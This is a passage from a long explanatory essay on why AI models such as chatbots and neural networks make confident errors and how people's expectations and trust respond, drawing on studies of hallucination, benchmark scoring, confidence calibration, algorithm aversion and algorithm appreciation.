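*V* is the number of valid statements and *E* the number of plausible false ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at that one threshold, and pretraining tends to keep it small. If nothing in the data separates true birthdays from false ones, the judge does little better than guessing and misjudges nearly half the statements. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so *V*/*E* is also small. Nearly all such birthdays that the model writes must therefore be wrong.

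The proof uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations occurring only once in a sample estimates how often the next observation will be new. Suppose the training data contain answers to 100 million questions about birthdays, and 20% of those questions appear only once. Then about 20% of future questions will probably be about people who are not in the data at all. After adjusting for "I don't know" answers and sampling error, the theorem gives a minimum error rate of about 18% for a calibrated model. The model should have no trouble with Einstein's birthday, which appears many times in the data.

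The theorem concerns models straight after pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to all others would never hallucinate. The theory's definition of falsehood is also open to some argument. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in the 2024 version, by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is a statement that belongs to the source of the training documents. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacked.

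Some false answers have causes other than rare facts. When asked ten times to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", the model that got the birthday wrong answered two or three each time. It miscounts because it receives the word in chunks (D/EEP/SEE/K) rather than letter by letter. A related model that spells out the word before answering counts the letters reliably. Other errors come from the training text, which contains many misconceptions.

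### Tests that reward guessing

Developers train the model further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues think this works less well than it could because the field's main tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first model guesses and is right a quarter of the time, while the second answers "I don't know".

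| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score with 1 point off for each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |
| Model that abstains | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

The model with 30 false answers wins under the usual scoring, so a developer who wants to lead the rankings has a reason to prefer it. The researchers examined ten popular tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

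They propose that each question should include a confidence target *t* and that a wrong answer should lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for an answer with probability *p* of being right is then *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is one point at *t* = 0.5, as in the table, and nine points at *t* = 0.9.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much of current systems' hallucination comes from the tests. That depends on how closely developers tune their models to those tests. Changes in calibration give some indirect support to the idea that later training does harm. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4. After pretraining, the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy, but the two matched less well after further training with feedback.

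### The confidence that chatbots state

People who use a chatbot rarely see its probabilities, but they can ask how sure it is. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) asked three models from 2024 how sure they were of their answers to multiple-choice science questions at three levels. The table gives GPT-4o's results in chemistry. Its last column adds the expected calibration error (ECE) to the accuracy, which assumes that GPT-4o was overconfident in every bin.

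| Level | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 79.0% | 12.5% | about 92% |
| College | 59.0% | 31.1% | about 90% |
| Expert | 35.0% | 48.5% | about 84% |

Accuracy fell by 44 points from the first row to the last, while confidence fell by only about eight. GPT-4o got 65% of the expert chemistry questions wrong but only 5% of the high-school biology questions, so a user would learn very little from a single error rate. The other two models, Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet, got 69% and 68% of the expert chemistry questions wrong, also with high confidence.

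*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test of 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. The test used six sets of questions, from science trivia to logic puzzles. On average, the models stated 88% confidence but were right 79% of the time. Xu and colleagues used different questions, so comparing the two studies' error rates doesn't show whether models improved.

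The nine-point gap also depends on the mix of questions. Nearly all the models were underconfident on the science trivia and reading questions, which were easy for them, and overconfident on the logic puzzles. The researchers dropped every question that any model had failed to answer in a usable form, which cut the number of logic puzzles from 230 to 86. They also excluded 54 responses such as "maybe", which were arguably the answers that best reflected the models' uncertainty.

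The LifeEval test varies difficulty without changing the subject. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. It has to predict the age at death and state how likely the prediction is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the real probability.

| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | Average real probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
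| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The real probability rose by 82 points between the hardest and easiest versions, but stated confidence rose by only 46. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the *hard-easy effect*. It can arise without pride or wishful thinking, because anyone whose confidence only partly adjusts to difficulty will be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

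Xu and colleagues compared their models with participants in a 2008 study and found that the models' confidence responded even less to difficulty than people's did. The comparison is fairly rough because the original questions were no longer available and the models had to answer different ones. The models also stated more confidence when told to answer as an expert than when told to answer as a layperson, although their accuracy was similar. Their stated confidence therefore partly reflects how experts and laypeople usually talk.

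Newer models may do better. On LifeEval, five reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, had an average expected calibration error of 3.7%, compared with 15.0% for six ordinary chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and real probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. But the difficulty of a LifeEval question is obvious from its wording, because a margin of one year is narrower than a margin of 20. A hard chemistry question may look easy to someone who doesn't know enough chemistry, and the same may be true of a model.

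Calibration also depends on how a model is asked for its confidence. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o estimate how many of ten questions it could answer, without answering them. This cut its expected calibration error (ECE) on expert chemistry from 48.5% to 16.1%. On easy questions the method sometimes increased the ECE, which rose from 1.4% to 17.1% for Llama-3-70B in college biology. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems to give better confidence estimates. The improvement carried over to science and trivia questions, but some miscalibration remained there, as it did for image networks on unfamiliar photographs.

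### Why confident errors are hard to notice

Unlike a crash or a chatbot's refusal, a confident wrong answer comes in the form the user expected and gives her no sign that she should look elsewhere. The confident wording can also make her more likely to believe it.

Suppose a chatbot can answer 79 of 100 questions correctly. If it declines the other 21, the user has to look up only those. If it answers them wrongly in the same tone as the rest, the user has to check all 100 answers to be sure of finding the errors. As Michael and colleagues put it, users who can't tell when they need another source must either watch the model constantly or stop using it. Confidence scores could reduce the checking, but only if wrong answers tend to have lower scores than right ones.

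A clerk could read the digits that the 1989 zip-code reader rejected, but nothing marked the ones it accepted and misread. The post office might learn of those errors only if somebody complained.

Repeating a question sometimes reveals that a model is guessing. The three birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' example contradicted one another, so anyone who saw all three would have known that at least two were wrong. Someone who asked only once would have received a plausible date and no sign that another attempt would produce a different one.

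## Why users expect few errors

Users more easily believe a confident wrong answer when they expect a correct one. They often form that expectation before they have seen the system do anything, so they can't be basing it on the system's track record.

### Predicting the errors of an unseen machine

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes a task in which students looked at about 200 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma. Each slide appeared for three-quarters of a second, and about half contained a soldier, sometimes well camouflaged. The students had to decide whether a soldier was there, with help from a "contrast detector", which the researchers told them was a computer routine that scanned each photograph for signs of a human being.

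In 2002 Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues published three experiments on visual detection, with nearly 275 students in total. They told the students that their aid was imperfect and asked how many errors it would make in 200 trials. On average, the students predicted 14.19 errors for a machine and 46.17 for a person.

Those are error rates of 7% and 23%. If half the slides contain a soldier, guessing produces about 100 errors in 200 slides. The students therefore expected a person to make about half as many errors as someone guessing, and a machine to make less than a third as many as the person.

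The students expected the aid to be very good but not perfect, with 14 errors in 200 slides, or 7%. That rate would have been too high for the 1989 zip-code reader, which had an error rate of 4.6% on handwritten digits, and far too low for AlexNet, which had a top-5 error rate of 16.4%. It would also have been too low for all the aids in one of the experiments in the 2001 report, which were right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time and so made 80, 50 or 20 errors in 200 slides.

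The aid was not a neural network either, so the result shows what people expected of a computer program in general. Many users probably don't know whether a program learned from examples or follows rules somebody wrote, in which case they would expect much the same from both. The experiment can't confirm this.

### The perfect automation schema

Psychologists use the word *schema* for a ready-made set of beliefs about a kind of thing. Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that people have a *perfect automation schema* with two parts. The first is a high expectation that machines will perform well, and the second is an all-or-none judgement that a machine is no good if it makes mistakes. People know that other people make mistakes, so a colleague's error surprises them less.

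The second part was meant to explain why the students said they favoured automated aids over human ones, yet were more likely to underuse the automated aids in the task. High expectations alone should have produced the opposite behaviour.

Merritt and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure the schema in 2015, with separate scales for high expectations and all-or-none thinking, and other researchers revised it in 2022. In the 2015 study, scores on the two scales were only weakly related. People with high expectations also tended to trust automation more, but people who thought in all-or-none terms did not. It therefore seems better to treat the schema as two separate beliefs than as a single mental model. For example, a radiologist can expect a network to make very few errors and still consider it useful after seeing one.

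Rieger and colleagues challenged both parts in 2023 with an online experiment that used a simulated X-ray task. Participants received advice that supposedly came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. They trusted the expert most, the AI less and the novice least. Their trust fell when the advice was wrong and recovered when it was right again, and they forgave the AI about as readily as they forgave the people.

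The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if people compare a machine with whoever they picture doing the task. Few students would picture an expert at spotting camouflaged soldiers in three-quarters of a second, so they probably compared the machine with somebody like themselves. Medicine has well-known experts, so participants asked about medicine may have compared the machine with one of them. If so, people expect a machine to beat an ordinary person but not a specialist. The experiments are also two decades apart, and by 2023 participants had probably read about AI mistakes, unlike the students in 2002.

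### Experience with ordinary computers

Most people learned what to expect from computers by using software that follows rules. A calculator gets 17 × 24 right every time, and a spreadsheet always adds up a column correctly. Someone who judges a neural network by this experience will expect errors to be rare, especially in mathematics.

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) asked 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT had correctly answered particular school mathematics problems. Another 222 people predicted whether a randomly chosen person had answered them correctly. They earned a small bonus for accuracy.

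| | Predictions about ChatGPT | Predictions about a random person |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted chance of a right answer | 80% | 64% |
| Share of predictions that were exactly 100% | 43% | 14% |

Only 3% of those predicting for ChatGPT answered 100% for every problem, so a few careless or very enthusiastic participants can't explain the 43%. Dreyfuss and Raux also found that the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people made predictions about them that were very close to everyone else's predictions about ChatGPT. Participants apparently pictured ChatGPT as a person who was very good at maths.

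That is indirect evidence for the idea that people's experience of calculators affects what they expect from a chatbot. A language model that answers from its own weights produces the answer to a sum in the same way as the rest of its text, and many people may not have known that.

Experience can also create habits that involve no conscious prediction. Dzindolet and colleagues begin their 2001 report with an American Airlines flight to Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The crew typed part of the code for a navigation beacon near Cali, and the flight computer listed the matching beacons. The crew picked the first on the list, as they had learned to do, but the computer's rules had put a different beacon first, the one at Bogotá, several dozen miles behind them. The aircraft turned towards it and hit a mountain.

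### The belief that machines are objective

A machine doesn't get tired or hold a grudge, so people may conclude that its answers are more accurate. In a 2019 study cited in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026), Logg and colleagues found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, particularly on questions with an objective answer. They called this "algorithm appreciation". *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of how AI affects people's judgement of their own abilities, describes a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues. Simply knowing that advice came from an AI could lead people to rely on it too much in risky decisions, even when it conflicted with other information they had and with their own interests.

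A system without moods can still be inaccurate. An image classifier can misread the same film in the same way every time. A speech recogniser has no opinion of the speaker, yet all the products Koenecke and colleagues tested did worse for Black speakers.

### Publicity and product names

Publicity for neural networks went beyond their abilities from the start. In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, an early neural network, on a computer that had learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The *New York Times* reported that the US Navy, which was paying for the research, expected the machine eventually to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. These predictions gave readers little idea of how simple the demonstrated task was, though nobody measured what readers came to believe.

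A product's name can affect what users think it can safely do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, published a survey in 2019 in which drivers learned only the names of five driver-assistance systems. Of the drivers asked about Tesla's "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it, although Tesla's instructions said to keep them on. No more than 33% thought this would be safe with any of the other systems.

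The survey is good evidence that a name alone can raise expectations, because the drivers had no other information. The name may have less effect on an owner who has driven the car for a year and knows much more about it.

### Confident wording

A chatbot's answers can also raise expectations through their length and tone. Koch describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues (2025), with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In another experiment in Koch's review, people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI expressed, and the effect lasted after the AI was no longer involved.

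People who work with a chatbot are also optimistic about the result. Koch summarises a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which 246 people solved logic problems like those in law school admission tests, with help from a language model. They scored about three points higher than is normal without help, but they overestimated their scores by about four points, so they expected fewer errors than they made.

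*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on wording, from two experiments. In the first, the researchers prompted three language models to answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and to include a phrase such as "I think" or "I'm 100% sure" with each answer. Crowdworkers rated how certain the phrases sounded, and classifiers trained on those ratings rated the phrases from two of the models. In the second, bilingual people saw difficult geography questions with only the opening words of an AI's answer, and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. Forty-five people did the task in each of French, German and Japanese, and all of them also did it in English.

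| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on a strongly worded answer | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated chance of both | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

Rathi and colleagues multiplied the first two rows to estimate how often a user would rely on a strongly worded wrong answer. This is only a rough guide, because the two rates come from different questions. The calculation also assumes that people are as likely to rely on wrong answers as on right ones, but someone who sees the whole answer may recognise that it is absurd.

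GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were right 89% of the time, and people relied on such wording 66% of the time. These figures don't show that people trusted strong wording too much, and they could mean people trusted it too little. The danger is clearer with a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, which was wrong 77% of the time when it used strong wording in German. A phrase such as "I'm certain" reads the same whichever model wrote it, so a user can't tell from the wording which error rate applies.

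Hedging doesn't always make users more cautious. GPT-4o hedged most often in Japanese, as Japanese speakers tend to do, with 59% of its phrases expressing weak certainty. But participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. If hedging is normal politeness in a language, it is a weaker sign that an answer may be wrong.

People relied even more on plain answers, such as "The answer is…", than on strongly worded ones. Models rarely state their confidence unless asked, so most of their answers are plain. Rathi and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion that training contributes to the problem, because the people who rate a model's answers during training prefer ones that sound certain.

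### Expecting errors in the wrong places

Users can correctly predict how many errors a system will make but be wrong about which cases it will get wrong, as Dreyfuss and Raux's main experiment shows. They used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international test of school mathematics, ranging from fourth grade to the end of high school. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong, based on about 40 answers per problem.

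The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for people. Its success was almost unrelated to how difficult people found the problems. It failed about a fifth of the problems that nearly everybody could solve and about a fifth of those that most people got wrong.

The participants tried ten problems themselves and then predicted how ChatGPT had done on them. Their average prediction of 80% was almost exactly right, but the pattern of their predictions was wrong.

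| | Easiest problems for people | Hardest problems for people |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted success, random person | 85% | 30% |
| Predicted success, ChatGPT | 90% | 65% |
| Actual success, ChatGPT | about 80% | about 80% |

Participants would expect about 10 errors in 100 of the easiest problems and 35 in 100 of the hardest, but they would get about 20 in each. Someone who checked only the hard problems would find 20 errors and miss the other 20, even though her total estimate of 45 was slightly too high. A radiologist who re-reads only the films that look hard to her takes the same risk.

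Dreyfuss and Raux call this *human projection* and describe it with a simple formula:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

Here λ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. Suppose 80% of people get a problem wrong and the AI gets it wrong 20% of the time. With a λ of 0.5, a user expects the AI to fail 50% of the time. If only 4% of people get the problem wrong, the same user expects the AI to fail 12% of the time, though the true figure is still 20%. In their model, λ is larger when a person has poorer information about which problems are difficult for the AI. They therefore don't call projection a bias, since how difficult a problem is for people may be the best guide available to someone who knows nothing else.

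### What people infer from one answer

Projection also affects what people learn from watching a system. If a strong pupil fails 1% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones, and a weak pupil fails 20% and 90%, the weak pupil is 20 times as likely to fail an easy problem but only about twice as likely to fail a hard one. Failure on an easy problem therefore reveals much more about a pupil's ability. Success on a hard problem, similarly, is much stronger evidence of ability than success on an easy one.

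Dreyfuss and Raux found that people reason about ChatGPT like this too. They showed participants a right or wrong answer it had given to an easy or hard problem, and asked them to revise a prediction about a different problem. A success raised the prediction more when the problem was hard, and a failure lowered it more when the problem was easy. Their estimates imply that the prediction would be about 11 points higher after a success on a problem that 80% of people fail than after a success on one that 10% fail. After a failure, the difference would be about 5 points. This reasoning was mistaken for ChatGPT, since a failure on an easy problem was no more informative than a failure on a hard one.

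ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, and human difficulty is sometimes a good guide to a model's errors. In the chemistry test by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o made about three times as many errors on expert questions as on high-school ones, so a user who expected more errors on questions people find harder would have been roughly right. But users usually don't know whether human difficulty is a good guide in their case, and the 2026 tests on winding lines suggest that models still fail on easy tasks.

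### Dividing work between people and AI

Someone who believes that a single level of ability explains all of an AI's results will expect an AI that succeeds on hard tasks to do even better on easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that a manager who judges how hard tasks are for an AI entirely by how hard they are for humans will settle on using the AI for everything or for nothing. In their model, a manager who stops using the AI also stops seeing its results, so a mistaken low opinion of it can last indefinitely.

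They tested this with two sets of mathematics problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, and the AI solved 66% of both. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or the AI, and saw after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. They then made a final choice for ten problems from each set.

| Final choice | Expected right answers out of 20 |
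|---|---|
| AI for hard problems, people for easy ones | 14.4 |
| AI for everything | 13.2 |
| People for everything | 10.1 |
| AI for easy problems, people for hard ones | 8.9 |

One group saw an AI presented as human-like, with the name Morgan, a matching logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group saw the same AI presented as a "black box", with no name and an impersonal description. At the end, 34% of the first group used the AI for everything, compared with 15% of the second. The best choice was also more common in the second group (73% compared with 55%).

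These groups had only 59 and 58 members. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black-box description also reduced the share who used the AI for everything, but it did not increase the share who made the best choice. Many participants in that sample misjudged which problems people found hard, so the researchers labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" in the second sample.

The black-box description also lowered people's opinion of the AI before they had seen any results, which could by itself make them use it less. Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for these initial opinions, and the difference was still about 20 percentage points. Using the AI for everything reduced scores fairly little here, by 1.2 answers out of 20. The reduction would be much larger in a job that consisted mostly of easy tasks the AI did badly.

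### Strange mistakes from a parenting chatbot

The same researchers tested projection outside mathematics with Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData.org, a website founded by the economist Emily Oster. Dewey uses a text-similarity score to match each question against a collection of questions and answers that people have already checked. When it fails, it usually gives a sound answer to a different question.

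The researchers looked for pairs of real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the same question in different ways. For example, when a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is useless, but a person might have misheard the question that way. An answer about the best brand of baby food is just as useless and much stranger. Other parents rated the answers, and the researchers kept five pairs in which both answers were equally unhelpful but one misunderstanding was more reasonable than the other.

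Researchers then showed 905 current or expecting parents three good conversations followed by two failures. About half saw reasonable failures, and the rest saw strange ones.

| | Reasonable failures | Strange failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles | 49% | 39% |
| Used the chatbot within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

The fall in the chatbot's expected accuracy was 80% larger after strange failures than after reasonable ones. The difference in later use was in the same direction but is much less certain, because it amounts to about 15 people in one group and 6 in the other.

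Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the parents read too much into the strange failures, since Dewey is usually helpful and doesn't measure similarity as people do. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test whether a strange failure predicts more failures than a reasonable one does. If so, the parents were partly right. The experiment does show that a system's reputation can depend on how human its errors look as well as how many it makes.

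### What people report in surveys

Surveys often show more cautious expectations. In September 2024, Besanson and Todeschini surveyed 300 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and 170 of them rated the importance of accurate output from AI tools both at work and in their personal lives.

| Importance of accuracy | At work | In personal life |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely important | 24.1% | 8.8% |
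| Very or extremely important | 67.0% | 32.9% |
| At least moderately important | 95.3% | 71.2% |

The survey measured how much people care about accuracy, not how many errors they expect. It also left "accurate" undefined, so some respondents may have taken it to mean no errors and others to allow a few small ones. Still, it shows that people apply different standards to the same kind of tool. They do not necessarily depend most on AI for the uses where they demand the most accuracy. When asked what would happen if their AI tools or apps became unavailable, 34.1% expected a significant impact on their personal lives and only 15.3% on their work.

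In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, more respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI tools (46%) than trusted it (33%), yet 84% used them or planned to. These answers are compatible, because a programmer can use a tool she distrusts and test everything it produces, but they don't show that programmers do test it.

People can honestly report distrust of a chatbot in a survey and still rely on it completely. Suppose a user thinks that a chatbot is wrong one time in five, can't tell which answers are wrong and has no time to check. Each answer is still more likely to be right than wrong, so her best bet is to accept it. She will then accept every answer while expecting a fifth of them to be false. Her survey response describes the answers as a whole, but she decides whether to accept each one separately. Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance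 allows for this.

The way a system presents its answers also matters. In one experiment reported by Dzindolet and colleagues in 2001, students saw the contrast detector's answer before giving their own. They were wrong on 27% of the slides where the detector was wrong, and on 13% of those where it was right. The researchers concluded that students were more likely to err by following the aid than by ignoring it.

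In related experiments, students saw the detector's decision only after making their own. At the end, they had to choose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the detector's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. Of those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% still chose their own. In one of these experiments, nearly a quarter of the students explained that they trusted the detector less than themselves. A survey question is more like this final choice, because it asks for an opinion of the machine as a whole. A radiologist who sees the network's reading beside each film is in the same position as the earlier students, who saw the detector's decision before making their own.

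## What seeing an error does to trust

A radiologist believes that her neural network misses one pneumonia in fifty. She then finds an obvious pneumonia on a film it marked "clear". Even a good network occasionally makes such a mistake, so a single miss may mean very little. But the fewer misses she expected, the harder it is to attribute this one to chance.

### How a high expectation makes one error costly

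Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives an idea of how much the expectation matters. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Two users each think there is a 5% chance that a system is broken, and both assume that a broken system errs half the time. They disagree only about how often a working system errs. If that rate is *e*, then after one error:

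chance that the system is broken = (0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × *e*)

| | User who expects a working system to err once in 200 cases | User who expects a working system to err once in ten cases |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the system is broken, before the error | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that it is broken, after the error | 84% | 21% |
| Expected error rate, before the error | 3% | 12% |
| Expected error rate, after the error | 42% | 18% |

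The optimistic user ends with a lower opinion of the system than the other user, despite starting with a higher one. Her reasoning is sound, because an error would be alarming if working systems erred in only one case in 200. If they err in one case in ten, her mistake was her initial expectation. The perfect automation schema includes a tendency to dismiss a machine once it fails, but a high expectation alone is enough to produce the collapse shown in the table.

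An early error also damages trust more than a late one. If the optimistic user sees ten correct answers before the first error, she will have almost ruled out a broken system, and the error raises the chance that it is broken to only about 0.5%. This assumes that a broken system was broken from the start. In practice, a hospital might buy a new scanner whose images the network can't handle, so a good record is less reassuring than the formula implies.

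### Algorithm aversion

The best-known experiments on this subject used a statistical model, not a neural network. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to play business school admissions officers and predict how successful real students had been, as a percentile of their class, from information such as test scores and interview quality. The model used the same information.

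Some participants first saw the model make 15 predictions, some made 15 themselves, some did both and some did neither. Those who took part in this stage learned the correct answer after each prediction. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth. Participants who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it, even though its predictions would have earned them an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own.

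The result held in two larger studies where people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, and the model made about half as much error as they did. It also held when participants chose between the model and another person. Across all five studies, 741 people saw both the model and a human make predictions, and 610 of them saw the model do better. In the four studies with a comparison group, people who had seen both were still less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. If we count only those who saw the model do better, the difference was statistically significant in three of the four.

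Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). The table compares ratings from people who had seen no predictions with ratings from people who had seen only that forecaster's predictions.

| Study | Model, unseen | Model, seen | Human, unseen | Human, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, model against oneself | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
| Airline passengers, model against oneself | 3.40 | 3.34 | 2.85 | 2.90 |
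| Airline passengers, larger repeat | 3.75 | 3.34 | 2.92 | 2.78 |
| Students, model against another person | 3.30 | 2.86 | 3.11 | 2.79 |

People started with more confidence in the model than in the human, but most of that gap disappeared once they had seen the model perform. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake. But in the last row, where the human was somebody else, seeing that person's errors lowered confidence by 0.32 points, not far short of the 0.44 for the model. People may therefore have been more lenient in the other rows partly because they were judging themselves.

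The model was also not very good at predicting students' success. If the students were spread evenly over the percentiles, someone who answered "50" every time would be off by 25 points on average. The model was off by about 23 and the participants by about 27. Anyone who saw the model's predictions had good reason to be disappointed, but not to prefer their own. This objection doesn't apply to the airline task, where the model was off by about four places and someone who always guessed the middle rank would be off by about 12.

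Participants' confidence in their own forecasts affected whether they chose the model, separately from their confidence in the model. In one study, Dietvorst and colleagues varied how close a prediction had to be to earn money. When a prediction within 20 percentiles was good enough, people became more confident in their own forecasts, no less confident in the model's, and less likely to choose the model. A radiologist may likewise ignore a network on a film she finds easy, without having a low opinion of the network.

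People who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in the model and the human forecaster at the end, yet most of them bet on the human. One reason may be that they had to accept all of the model's predictions or none. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

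### Algorithm appreciation

Other experiments seem to have found the opposite. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph. They then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds (the correct answer was 164), and allowed a second guess. Half the participants read that the advice came from other people and half that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged people's guesses from an earlier experiment.

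Two more experiments used the same design for other predictions. The table shows the weight of advice, which is how far a participant moved from their initial estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two.

| Task | Participants | Advice "from people" | Advice "from an algorithm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Positions of songs in the charts | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
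| Whether one person would like another | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

The advice was an average of many people's estimates, so it was probably much better than any one participant's guess and deserved a weight well above a half. Both groups gave it too little weight, and "appreciated" the algorithm means only that participants discounted the advice less when they were told it came from an algorithm than when they were told it came from people.

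Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a society for the study of judgement and decision making, to predict the outcome of the romantic experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but people gave the algorithm's advice about 0.12 more.

These researchers may have been thinking of the 2015 experiments, which don't conflict with this result. Nobody in the three advice experiments learned how accurate the algorithm had been. As Logg and colleagues point out, the people in the 2015 study who had seen no predictions, and so didn't know the model's accuracy either, also chose the model more often than the human. The evidence from both papers suggests that people start with a fairly good opinion of an algorithm and lower it when they see it make mistakes.

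The preference for algorithms has limits even when no errors are visible. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues gave 403 participants the airline task and found that the preference weakened when the alternative to the algorithm was the participant's own estimate rather than someone else's. National security professionals, who make forecasts regularly, relied on algorithmic advice less than ordinary participants did, which reduced their accuracy. A radiologist is more like these professionals than like someone guessing weights for a small bonus, so her first reaction to a network may be less favourable than most of these experiments suggest.

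### Which human the machine is compared with

People may prefer an algorithm to a stranger but not to a doctor. In two studies described in the Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?*, people strongly preferred a human expert to an AI for advice on their health and finances, and the preference appeared to be stronger for health. Rieger and colleagues' participants similarly trusted an AI less than an expert but more than a novice.

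People tend to trust a machine more than a human peer. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* describes an experiment with over 1,300 Greek teachers, who were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh grade from an AI than from another teacher. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with other participants as advisers on reasoning questions. People sided with the chatbot 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time, even though they learned the correct answer after each conversation and some advisers had been wrong in half of the earlier conversations.

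That last comparison involves persuasiveness as well as trust, because the advisers had to argue for their answers. A chatbot can produce a fluent scientific argument in seconds, while a student may struggle to explain an answer that she knows is right. Logg and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the label on identical advice, although this made the situation less realistic.

### Forgiving a person and forgiving a machine

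The experiments so far mostly concern whom people choose after seeing a series of predictions. Other experiments have tested how people respond to one piece of bad advice after a run of good advice. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reported on one co-authored by Andrew Prahl, in which people who received bad advice from a computer quickly began to ignore its instructions, while many of those with a human adviser kept following that person's instructions.

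A more recent study appears to agree, but it measured people's behaviour and their confidence separately. Participants judged weight or attractiveness with an adviser that was accurate at first and then made a large error. According to OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a consultancy's summary of the research, participants who had received an apology cut the weight they gave to an AI's advice by 0.45 and to a human expert's by 0.34, but their confidence in the advice did not fall significantly more for the AI than for the human. These figures are second-hand, so they are weaker evidence than the others in this section. If they are right, they would help explain why Rieger and colleagues, who looked at trust, found that people forgave an AI about as readily as a person. People might report similar trust in both advisers while following the AI less.

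Being angry about an error is different from losing trust. In *Why human mistakes hurt more?*, Qin, Zhou and Zhong varied whether a person or an AI had made an error and how serious it was. The 250 participants had stronger negative emotions towards the person, whether the error was minor or severe. This doesn't mean that they would prefer the AI's advice next time. A patient may be furious with a doctor for carelessly overlooking a fracture and still expect the doctor to take more care in future. Few people would be angry with a thermometer that gave a wrong reading, but they might well stop using it.

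### Errors on easy tasks

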